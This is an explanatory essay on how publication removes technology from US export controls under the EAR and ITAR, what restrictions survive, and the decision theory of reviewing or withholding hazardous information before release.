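# How publication takes information out of export control, and whether the decision to publish can be controlled

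## How export controls reach information

Export controls are laws that require people to get government permission before sending certain things to a foreign country or a foreign national. Most of those things are goods, such as machine tools, missile parts or advanced chips. The United States also controls know-how, such as designs, formulas, software and instructions for running a factory process. These controls apply whether the know-how is shipped abroad as drawings, emailed, or explained by an American engineer to a foreign colleague inside the United States. For most unclassified civilian know-how, though, the controls stop once somebody has made the information available to the public. A company may need a licence to email instructions for a process to one engineer abroad, but if it posts the same instructions on an open website, anyone may then send them to anyone.

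Governments license know-how mainly because it can substitute for goods. Blocking the sale of a machine achieves little if the buyer can get the drawings and build it at home, and a buyer who has learned the process can repeat it without the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the civilian controls, applies the same reasoning to goods made with the know-how. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, some goods made entirely abroad fall within US jurisdiction because they are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. The controls also apply inside American laboratories because people carry know-how too. *Deemed exports*, a University of Nevada, Reno page for its researchers, explains that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

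### Two sets of rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, and some of the less sensitive military items. With certain exclusions, an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction, if it is in the United States or if it is of US origin, wherever it is located. Such an item does not necessarily need a licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that concern it, and each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and can go to most destinations and customers without a licence. In the EAR, "technology" means roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item.

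The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers them under the Arms Export Control Act, and the items they cover are on the United States Munitions List. The ITAR call know-how "technical data", which includes blueprints, plans, instructions and other information required to design, make, operate or repair a defence article. Exporting technical data generally needs State's approval whatever the destination, with limited exemptions, which is a stricter default than the EAR's. An item that State alone controls is not subject to the EAR, so exporters first need to establish which department controls their item.

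There are two regimes largely for historical reasons. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule that rewrote many of the terms used here, BIS explained that the two sets of regulations rest on different statutes and developed over decades with little coordination between the agencies. As a result, they often use different words for the same idea, or the same word for different ideas. The 2016 rule brought some of the definitions closer together, but others still differ.

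### What counts as exporting information

Information can be exported without leaving the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person exports technology by sending it out of the United States in any manner or by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release is called a "deemed export" because the law treats the technology as having gone to that person's own country. The ITAR definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 120.50*, also covers both cases. The EAR's deemed export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs.

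A working definition of a "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, green card holder, refugee, asylee or member of another protected group, and the term includes foreign companies. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the EAR assign a person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every country of which the person is or has ever been a citizen, along with any current permanent residency. If an engineer born in China later became a Canadian citizen, showing her a controlled design in Ohio is an export to Canada under the EAR, and to both Canada and China under the ITAR. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research firms, biochemical companies and the medical and computer sectors as the typical applicants for deemed export licences.

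Most of these cases depend on whether there has been a "release." Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on technology or source code in speech or writing. A factory tour or a phone call can be a release. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at a piece of equipment is not necessarily enough, since the visitor may be unable to learn from it how to develop or produce the equipment. BIS also explained that potential access is not a release. If a foreign employee could open a folder of controlled drawings but never has, the drawings have not been released to him.

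By the same reasoning, when a hacker uses a stolen password to take technology from a company's database, BIS considers the hacker responsible for the release, not the unwitting company. Similarly, a firm that sends unclassified technology abroad under end-to-end encryption that meets BIS's standards has not exported it, provided the firm does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo.

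An American who gives technology to another American inside the United States is not exporting it either. Controlled technology can therefore pass among many Americans without anyone applying for a license, and each of them could then publish it.

### Licences and penalties

A licence is a government's written permission for a particular transfer or series of transfers. It names the item, the recipient and the use, and often carries conditions. Whether an exporter needs one under the EAR depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Licence exceptions are standing permissions for some transfers that would otherwise need a licence. BIS decides applications under the EAR, usually after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls decides applications under the ITAR. An exporter who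 is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification.

The recipient alone can create the need for a licence. On 2 October 2026 BIS announced a $2 million settlement with Lambda Research Corporation, an American maker of optical design software, over 66 alleged violations. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), the software was EAR99, or believed to be, so most foreign customers could have received it without a licence. But Lambda's customers included Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and a Chinese firm, Shenzhen SiCarrier, both of which were for some of the period on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. BIS counted providing the USB keys that unlocked the software as a transfer of access to it. It also objected to automatic updates that kept reaching a customer after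 BIS had listed it. A company can therefore violate export controls without shipping a product or making a new decision.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (text on FindLaw), a person who wilfully violates the EAR faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual faces up to 20 years in prison. The Arms Export Control Act sets the same maximum criminal penalties for wilful violations of the ITAR. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. BIS's *Penalties* lists the EAR maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The State Department's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025) lists the ITAR equivalent as $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

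Agencies normally raise these civil fines every January. They did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data that the formula needs. In a memorandum, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), the director of the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to keep using the 2025 levels. Pending legislation could raise the fines, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

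For many companies, a denial order is the worse threat. It bars them from any transaction subject to the EAR and prohibits others from taking part in an export transaction with them. After certain criminal convictions, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

Enforcement has become harsher, although one or two large cases can greatly change a year's penalty total. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million the year before. Of the 2025 total, $108 million was administrative, and most of that came from a single $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China.

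The State Department has also punished transfers of information alone. *Company to Pay $20 Million to Settle Export Violation Charges*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a settlement over technical data that a US company allegedly sent to Germany and China and released to its own foreign-person employees between 2012 and 2018.

### Published information and fundamental research

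All of this applies to technology that is subject to the EAR, and most published information is not. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The exceptions are certain encryption software and certain computer files for making firearms. BIS confirmed that publication has this effect when it adopted the current wording in 2016. Nobody needs BIS's permission to send published information anywhere, even to a recipient for whom BIS would have refused a licence before publication. The ITAR have a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", but State's position is that technical data needs government approval before its release.

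Being outside the EAR is a stronger condition than not needing a licence. EAR99 software needs no licence for most customers, but BIS can still forbid its sale to a particular one, as Lambda found. BIS has no such power over published information, but it keeps some authority over people. The EAR still covers certain activities by Americans, anywhere in the world, that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to missiles.

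A separate exclusion, in section 734.8, covers fundamental research, and readers often confuse it with the exclusion for published information. The published-information exclusion applies once the public can get the information. The fundamental research exclusion applies earlier, to technology or software that arises during the research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The idea goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, a presidential directive of 1985. The exclusion allows a professor to discuss unpublished results with a foreign doctoral student without a deemed export licence. Both universities and companies can use it.

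The exclusion has limits. It covers the results of research but not the inputs, so controlled designs that a sponsor gives a laboratory remain subject to the EAR. It covers technology and software but not physical objects, so a prototype built in open research is not exempt. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by agreeing to secrecy. If a contract lets a sponsor veto publication, the results are subject to the EAR until the restriction ends. A short delay to protect patent rights does not remove the exclusion, and neither does a sponsor's review to keep its own confidential information out of a paper. Work that researchers voluntarily submit to government review also keeps the exclusion if they release it in line with the outcome.

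The test depends on whether researchers are free to publish and intend to. Oddly, this means a group that commits to withholding a sensitive result brings that result under the controls, while a group that plans to put everything online stays outside them. The rule suits its original purpose of keeping ordinary open science free of export licensing, but it gives the government very little control over the rarer case of open research with dangerous results.

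Classification of government secrets and the Atomic Energy Act's rules on nuclear weapons information work differently, because an unauthorised disclosure does not by itself end legal control under either.

For everything else, a government that wants to keep hazardous know-how from spreading can require a licence to publish it. It can instead ask people to submit the work for review first, but let them decide whether to publish. Or it can accept that it cannot control published information and concentrate on the materials, equipment, services and people needed to use it.

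## What happens to controlled information when it is published

Section 734.7(a) of the EAR excludes published information. According to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the technology or software must be unclassified and available to the public, with no restrictions on passing it on.

### The three conditions

When commenters asked BIS in 2016 to define "unclassified," it answered that the term covers any information that has not been classified under Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on national security secrets. Information can therefore be unclassified even if a company has marked it "confidential" or it is on the Commerce Control List.

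For "available to the public", the regulation has a list of five routes:

- a subscription that any individual can obtain or buy
- a library or other public collection that is open to the public and lends or supplies documents
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend
- unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a website that is open to the public
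- submission of a manuscript or similar work to certain people, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

The list follows the words "such as", so its entries are examples and other routes can count. The definition sets no minimum audience or period. In 2016 one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule did not specify how long a posting had to stay up. Another warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". BIS kept the definition despite both comments.

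BIS explained that copyright and ownership of the physical copy do not count as restrictions on dissemination. A textbook is therefore published even though its readers may not reprint it. A confidentiality agreement, however, is the kind of restriction that keeps information under the EAR.

Unlike the other routes, the manuscript route in paragraph (a)(5) treats information as published before the public can read it. An author needs no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign co-author, journal editor or reviewer, or to the organisers of an open conference. In 2016 BIS added researchers conducting fundamental research to the permitted recipients. The paragraph covers datasets, formulas, images and algorithms as well as prose. The route requires neither notice to BIS nor acceptance by the journal, but the author must intend the work to become public if it is accepted.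 An author who gave up on a rejected paper and then emailed it to a foreign manufacturer could not rely on this route, since the email would not be a submission for publication.

None of these conditions depends on whether the publisher is the company that developed the technology, an employee acting alone, or a stranger who obtained a copy. In 2016 a commenter pointed out that the definition did not seem to address a posting by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed, and replied that other laws and regulations deal with such cases. Whether a leak has the same effect as an authorised release is a harder question than that reply suggests.

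The conditions also do not depend on how dangerous the information is. Instructions for making an ordinary EAR99 product stop being subject to the EAR under the same conditions as instructions for a process that need a BIS license for export to almost every country. Even the exceptions for encryption software and gun files depend on the kind of file, not on a BIS assessment of the harm a particular publication might cause.

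### One document in four moves

Suppose an American company has a manual for a manufacturing process. The process is on the Commerce Control List, and BIS requires a licence to send the manual to the country where a certain engineer works.

1. **The company emails the manual to the engineer.** It needs a licence. Moving the engineer to Ohio would not help, because of the deemed export rule.

2. **The company posts the manual on an open website.** It does not need a licence, although the engineer can now download the manual, and so can anyone else in his country or any other.

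3. **The company emails the posted manual to the engineer.** It does not need a licence for this either. The file and the recipient are the same as in the first move, but the manual is no longer subject to the EAR.

4. **The company improves the process and keeps the new manual private.** The improvement is not available to the public, so if it still falls within the control list entry, emailing it to the engineer needs a licence. The parts of the new manual that repeat the old one remain outside the EAR.

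Posting a file also sends it abroad, but an export that makes information public is itself outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained this before the regulations took their current wording. It used to print official questions and answers alongside them, and the 2011 edition includes a question from a scientist who wants to send a paper to a foreign publisher. The research is in a field that needs a licence for every country except Canada. BIS answered that the scientist does not need one, because the EAR do not cover technology "that is made public by the transaction in question".

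In the same questions and answers, BIS treated patented information as outside the EAR "to the extent it is disclosed" on the public record, so a company that has published part of a process still needs to check whether the rest is controlled.

The company therefore needs permission to tell one engineer but not to tell everyone. This makes some sense if the purpose of a licence is to choose among recipients. BIS can allow a factory in one country to have a process and refuse a factory in another, but it can no longer make that choice once everyone has the process. Still, the rule gives the least supervision to the disclosure that reaches the most people, including those BIS would have refused.

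Most companies would not publish a valuable process just to avoid a licence application, because their competitors could then use it. Commercial secrecy therefore protects a lot of controlled know-how that the EAR would allow its owner to publish. This protection is much weaker when the holder makes no money from secrecy, as with an academic, a campaigner or an angry former employee.

### Paywalls, closed forums and click-through agreements

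Information on an open website is clearly published. Many documents are available only to some people or on certain terms, and whether they count as published depends on the details.

Charging for access does not by itself prevent information from being published, since the regulation refers to subscriptions for anyone who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information. An ordinary scientific journal qualifies. BIS used to be stricter about price. In its 2011 answers, it said that a consulting firm's handbooks on designing and building chip factories were subject to the EAR because their price was above the cost of reproducing and distributing them. The handbooks sold for about $15,000 each and cost about $500 each to publish.

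That price test is not in the current text. But BIS said in 2016 that the new definition kept the same scope as the old one, so it would be risky to assume that any price is now acceptable. It is safer to ask whether the seller will sell to anyone. A firm that offers its handbook only to clients it has chosen is not offering it to the public, whatever it charges.

Under the 2011 answers, information in a library open to the public was outside the EAR even if a bookseller or database charged a high price for it, and BIS confirmed in 2016 that university libraries are open to the public. But BIS said of one unpublished doctoral thesis that it was not publicly available unless it was readily available in the university library, for example in open stacks with a catalogue entry.

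Whether posting information on a members-only forum counts as publishing it depends on who can become a member. In 2011 BIS treated information on an electronic bulletin board as public if anyone in a given community could subscribe, regardless of the subscription price, and if the uploader owned or originated the information and charged nothing for it. The current text has no ownership condition. A forum that accepts everyone who registers would probably qualify today as a site available to the public. A forum whose moderators admit only people they know, or only employees of certain firms, probably would not.

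BIS has, however, treated some selective gatherings as open. One 2011 question concerned a conference that scientists could apply to attend, but to which the organisers invited only those they judged to be the leading researchers in the field. BIS considered it open unless the organisers banned all notes and personal records. It is unclear whether BIS would give the same answer under the current wording, which requires "unlimited distribution" at an event "generally accessible to the interested public". BIS seems to have been stricter about factory tours, which had to be open to the whole public, including the factory's competitors.

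A file that anyone can download for free after accepting a click-through agreement is published if the agreement is only a disclaimer. If users must promise not to share the file, that promise restricts further dissemination, and the file remains subject to the EAR however many people have downloaded it.

Some cases fall between these. Copyright does not count as a restriction, but a contractual promise not to redistribute can go further than copyright does, and section 734.7 gives no test for telling them apart. Many agreements also forbid users to send the file to embargoed countries. Read literally, that is a restriction on dissemination, so a clause added to comply with export controls could keep the file subject to those controls. A publisher who wants to be certain would have to drop the clause or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The same uncertainty affects the licence terms of some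 downloadable AI models.

### What falls away

Published information comes first in the list of information and software that the Bureau of Industry and Security treats as not subject to the EAR, in section 734.3(b)(3). The list also includes the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses, and published patents and patent applications. Once information is on this list, BIS loses several powers together:

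- It can no longer require a licence because of the item's ECCN and the country of destination.
- It can no longer require one because the recipient is on the Entity List.
- It can no longer require one because of what the recipient will do with the information, unless a US person's own activity falls under the separate rules described below.

Publication also takes information out of end-use controls, which matters more as BIS relies more on them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule, released on 16 November 2026, that requires a licence when an exporter knows that certain advanced chips are destined for a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. The rule also covers associated software and technology. But a published design document would not be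 subject to the EAR, so its author would not have to find out which data centres were using it.

The exclusion covers only technology and software. Publishing a machine's drawings does not remove the machine from the EAR, so shipping it may still need a licence even when anyone can lawfully email the drawings.

### What survives

Three kinds of restriction can still apply to people who work with published information.

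The most important under the EAR is section 744.6, which regulates what Americans do rather than what they send. According to eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a US person needs a licence to "support" any of the following:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a listed group of countries
- missiles, in two groups of countries that BIS designates
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world
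- whole plants for making certain chemical weapons precursors, outside the countries of the Australia Group (a group of governments that coordinate controls on chemical and biological items)
- military-intelligence users and uses in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and certain other countries.

"Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist or benefit one of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a proposed rule, confirms that the licence requirement applies to assistance of proliferation concern even if no item subject to the EAR is involved. An American engineer hired to explain a published process to a foreign missile programme may therefore need a licence, even if all the material she uses is on the internet.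 BIS will refuse the licence if her help would make a material contribution to the missiles.

Congress has endorsed this approach. The Export Control Reform Act directs the president to control exports and also US persons' activities connected with weapons of mass destruction, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it rewrote the section in January 2021.

Section 744.6 also restricts helping China and some other countries make advanced chips. Paragraph (d)(1)(ii) excludes information and software that are published, or that result from fundamental research, from the chip restrictions in paragraph (c)(2), but not from the weapons restrictions in paragraph (b). An American can therefore send a published paper on chipmaking to a Chinese chip factory without breaching the chip restrictions. But she cannot assume that she may help a chemical weapons programme because the chemistry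 is in a textbook.

It is less clear whether publishing could itself be "support". Much of the definition concerns moving items between or within foreign countries, or working for someone, and putting a paper online for the general public does not fit either well. It would fit better if the author posted the paper as part of a job for the weapons programme. The section also applies only to US persons, so it does not restrict a foreign engineer abroad who does the same work with the same public documents.

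The ITAR go further than section 744.6, because their rule on "defence services" is not limited to weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Although section 125.1(a), on eCFR, excludes information in the public domain, the ITAR also regulate these services, which under eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, as of June 2026, include helping foreign persons to design, make, repair or use defence articles, and training foreign forces. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, a US person needs the State Department's approval for a defence service even if all the information she relies on is in the public domain. An American who trains a foreign army from manuals that anyone can buy therefore needs approval for the training but not for the manuals.

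The State Department has considered narrowing this definition. According to the law firm Steptoe (2015), a 2011 proposal would have covered only assistance that used something other than public-domain data. In 2015 the department replaced that proposal with one that, for much of the assistance, depended on whether the person giving it already knew related US technical data. The current definition contains neither limit.

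The third kind of restriction comes from a researcher's own agreements. If a contract or grant requires a sponsor's approval before publication, publishing without it is still a breach. The 2011 questions and answers cover the case of a researcher whose Department of Energy grant required clearance. BIS answered that the publication would not be subject to the EAR, but that publishing in violation of the grant might lead to administrative, civil or criminal sanctions under other laws.

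In another of those answers, BIS treated disclosure to one person differently from publication, even when both broke the same contract. If researchers had agreed to security controls in a Defense Department contract and then sent results to a foreign colleague in violation of them, the transfer would be subject to the EAR. If they published the results in violation of the contract, BIS said that the EAR were not the means of enforcing it, though the researchers would still face penalties under other law. BIS moved the substance of the rule on contract controls into section 734.8 in 2016.

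A person who breaks a promise not to publish can face severe penalties, but these do not make the information secret again. Readers of the published version can pass it on without a licence.

### Why the exclusion exists

One reason for excluding published information from export control is that science depends on researchers being able to publish and discuss one another's work. The fundamental research exclusion rests on the same idea. The needs of science also explain why authors can send drafts to foreign reviewers without a licence, since an exclusion for published papers would be of little use if they needed one. They explain less well why a company's factory manual, written for profit and never intended for a journal, is also excluded once someone posts it.

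Free speech better explains why the EAR do not control published information. Requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint, because the government could stop speech before it was made, and US courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The EAR avoid most of this conflict by leaving the act of publication alone. However, this argument applies more clearly to a person who posts a manual than to a company that later emails it to a customer as part of a sale.

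The main reason not to control a later email of published information is that the control would be futile. In 2011 BIS explained why patented information was outside the EAR even when users had to pay to use it. Anyone could get the information from the public record and disclose it further, so "it is impossible to impose export controls that deny access to the information". If an engineer can download a published manual himself, requiring a licence to email it to him delays an honest exporter without keeping the manual from him.

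The 2016 commenters noticed a limit to the futility argument. It is strong when copies are already everywhere but weak when a file has been on an obscure page for an hour and nobody has found it, because a licence requirement might still keep the information from a foreign buyer who did not know where to look. The EAR do not distinguish between these cases, so an exporter can tell whether a document is published without estimating how far it has spread. However, BIS loses jurisdiction over some information that it could still have kept from a particular buyer.

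The United States shares this exclusion with other governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use items to control, which each member applies through its own law. The General Technology Note in its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) excludes technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information necessary for patent applications. The export control guide from Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, states the exclusion in the same words. BIS said in 2016 that its definition of "published" was substantially the same as the wording used by Wassenaar and the three other groups that coordinate controls on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological items.

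This makes it harder for one country to close the gap by itself. If BIS started to require licences for a kind of published technology, a Canadian firm could still send the same document from Toronto, because Canada's rules exclude published technology. To prevent that, Canada would have to change its rules, or BIS would have to find a way to apply its own to the Canadian firm.

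## In what sense the exit is irreversible

Calling publication irreversible can mean that the law cannot bring the information back under control, or that nobody can retrieve the copies. The first claim is only partly true, because BIS can amend its own rules. The second is much closer to true, although some releases are easier to contain than others.

### Changing the rule

The exclusion for published information is a regulation, and BIS has narrowed it before. In 2020, BIS added an exception for gun files, which is in the current text on eCFR but not in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). BIS could write a similar exception for another kind of file and word it to cover files already online. Anyone who wanted to email such a file abroad would then have to check again whether they needed a licence.

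The new rule would apply only to exports made after it took effect, so a lawful email sent last year would not become a violation. BIS would have to describe the files precisely enough for exporters to recognise them, and a publisher might challenge the rule on free speech grounds. The rule would not change other countries' exclusions.

### Getting the copies back

Suppose the company from the earlier example has had its manufacturing manual online for a year when BIS brings it back under control. The company takes down the page and stops emailing the manual, but the foreign engineer who downloaded it still has his copy. BIS could legally forbid him to send it on to a third country, because the EAR apply to US-origin items wherever they are. To enforce that, BIS would have to learn that he had a copy, prove that he had sent it, and find some way to punish him. A renewed control therefore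 mainly restrains the firms and universities that check the rules and follow them. It could still do some good, because large American websites would probably stop hosting the file, and a buyer who did not yet have it would have to look harder.

US rules on classified information are separate from export controls but address the same practical problem of taking back information after its release. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.13 Classification prohibitions and limitations*, an agency that has properly declassified and released a document can classify it again only if the information is "reasonably recoverable" without drawing undue attention to it. The agency must know most of the people who hold the information and be able to contact them. For a document in a public archive, it considers how long the document was available, how much researchers used it, and whether anyone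 copied or publicised it. For a document on the internet, it considers how many times people accessed it, and in what form. Even if the agency reclassifies the document, it can only ask holders without security clearances to sign an acknowledgement that they have been told about the change.

An attempt to recover a document can make people look for it, because an agency that demands the return of an obscure file signals that the file is worth having.

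Whether a release can be undone usually depends most on the number of copies. An author can contact ten known colleagues who have a file, but not a thousand strangers who have downloaded it. File size matters less. A short formula can spread in a photograph or from memory, while a very large file is slower to copy and fewer people will keep it. But the learned numbers, or "weights", of an AI model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at one byte each, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and copying can start again from one surviving copy.

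Other factors affect how useful a copy is. Software that needs regular updates or a key from its maker becomes less useful when the maker stops supplying them, so the maker keeps some control after handing over the file. A design document needs no updates, though it may become obsolete. Instructions may be of little use to someone without the hands-on skill to carry them out, and the government can still control the teaching of that skill.

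A developer that has never given out a model's weights can still withdraw access to the model, which a developer that has published them cannot do. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Customers used these models through Anthropic's service and did not have the weights. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide.

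### Why it pays to find out first

Economists studied this kind of decision in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces the uncertain future values with their averages, and then picks the larger total, will build too often, because he ignores that he could wait a year and decide when he knows more, a choice he loses if he builds now. The value of the information he gains by keeping the choice open is called "quasi-option value", or option value.

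The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest owner who can wait to learn whether the forest is valuable before deciding whether to clear it. Clearing it later yields 140 in either case. Preserving it yields 320 in total if it is valuable, but only 60 if it isn't. By waiting, the owner can get 320 if the forest is valuable and 140 if it isn't.

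Likewise, an author who holds back a paper this month can still publish it next month, but publishing it this month cannot be undone. Waiting has option value only if somebody uses the time to learn whether the paper is dangerous. As the OECD points out, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

An irreversible action can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the 1974 article's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs in the usual way. An author who has good reason to think a result harmless should publish it.

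The original result also covers only all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. Posting a file is close to all-or-nothing, but an author can often publish the findings without the method. Economists have disagreed about whether the result holds for such choices of degree. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

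### What a review is worth

Suppose that someone can either publish an item at once or first send it to perfect reviewers, who always know whether it is hazardous. She publishes it if it is harmless and withholds it if it is not. Compared with publishing at once, her expected gain from review is

p(1 − q)(H − B) − c

where:

- p is the chance that the item is hazardous
- q is the chance that someone else publishes it anyway
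- H is the harm if a hazardous item becomes public
- B is the benefit of publishing the item
- c is the cost of the review, including the delay.

Review changes the outcome only if the item is hazardous, which has probability p. Even then, withholding it helps only if nobody else publishes it, which has probability 1 − q. Withholding then avoids the harm H but loses the benefit B. The holder bears c in every case.

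With the invented numbers H = 1000, B = 15, c = 1, p = 0.02 and q = 0, the gain is 0.02 × 985 − 1 = 18.7. If q is 0.95 instead, the gain is about zero, because the item nearly always becomes public whatever the holder does.

Comparing review with publishing at once slightly overstates the value of review. Publishing without review has an expected value of 15 − 20 = −5, so a careful holder who could not get a review would withhold the item. The OECD measures option value against the better of the two immediate choices, here withholding, which makes the gain 13.7. Review can be worthwhile even when publishing at once has a positive expected value. If p is 0.01, that value is +5, and review adds another 8.85. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) likewise argues that postponing an investment can be best even if its expected net value is positive.

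The formula accounts for irreversibility through H. If the author could recall the item in time to prevent 99% of the harm, H would fall to 10, which is less than B, and she would do better to publish everything and withdraw the mistakes.

### Several holders

The formula assumes a single decision-maker, but several people often hold the same information, and under section 734.7 it does not matter which of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this makes release too likely even when everyone means well. Suppose ten laboratories have the same hazardous result, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of release is about 40%. With fifty laboratories it is about 92%. For N holders, each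 with a chance e of error, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − e)^N.

When several people hold the same information, the most optimistic one makes the decision for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each holder allow for this by asking what she would believe if all the others had decided against publishing. In one version of their model, someone acting alone should go ahead if her estimate of the net benefit is above zero, but with four holders, she should do so only if it is at least one standard deviation above zero.

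One of the paper's historical cases is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which in the paper's account set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but he could not take back what he had told his colleagues.

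The curse also affects q. If each of the ten laboratories has a 5% chance of publishing, each faces a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine will. With the invented numbers above, this reduces the value of review for one laboratory from 18.7 to 11.4. If the other nine also used perfect reviewers, q would be zero and the value would return to 18.7. The prediction that "someone else will publish it anyway" can therefore be self-fulfilling. If all ten publish because each expects the others to, they are all correct, but together they could have prevented the release.

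The 40% figure depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. Scientists in one field have similar training and read the same papers, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If their mistakes matched exactly, the chance of release would be only 5%.

The curse also works in reverse when any one reviewer can veto a paper. If each of ten reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless paper, the paper has a 40% chance of being blocked. A majority vote avoids both problems, and in the model it does nearly as well as knowing the true value.

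Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that institutions already deal with the curse in many fields. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Hazardous publications often fall into these groups, and once they are public, no later stage can withdraw them.

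A more basic objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this themselves, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online post, treats the historical record as evidence against Bostrom and colleagues' advice. Their answer to the objection is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. This is reasonable, but it makes the case for caution depend on how much deference a given field already has.

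### Objections to waiting

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they catch only half of the hazardous items and wrongly block 10% of the harmless ones. With the original numbers, the gain from review falls from 18.7 to about 7.4. If only one item in 500 is hazardous, the same reviewers do more harm than good, with a gain of about −1.5. Imperfect review therefore makes most sense for narrow fields where hazards are fairly common.

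Sometimes nobody can learn whether an item is hazardous without releasing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning", and their example is an oil company that has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can then disappear, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. This is partly true of publication, because outside readers find errors and dangers that reviewers miss. But the oil company can drill a few exploratory wells before developing the whole field, and an author can show a paper to a small group who agree not to share it.

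Withholding can also do permanent damage. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs in one direction. An author can later publish a treatment method they withheld, but this does not help the patients who died in the meantime. In the formula, these losses are part of c. With the original numbers, review stops being worthwhile once c reaches 19.7, and during an epidemic a short delay could easily push c past that.

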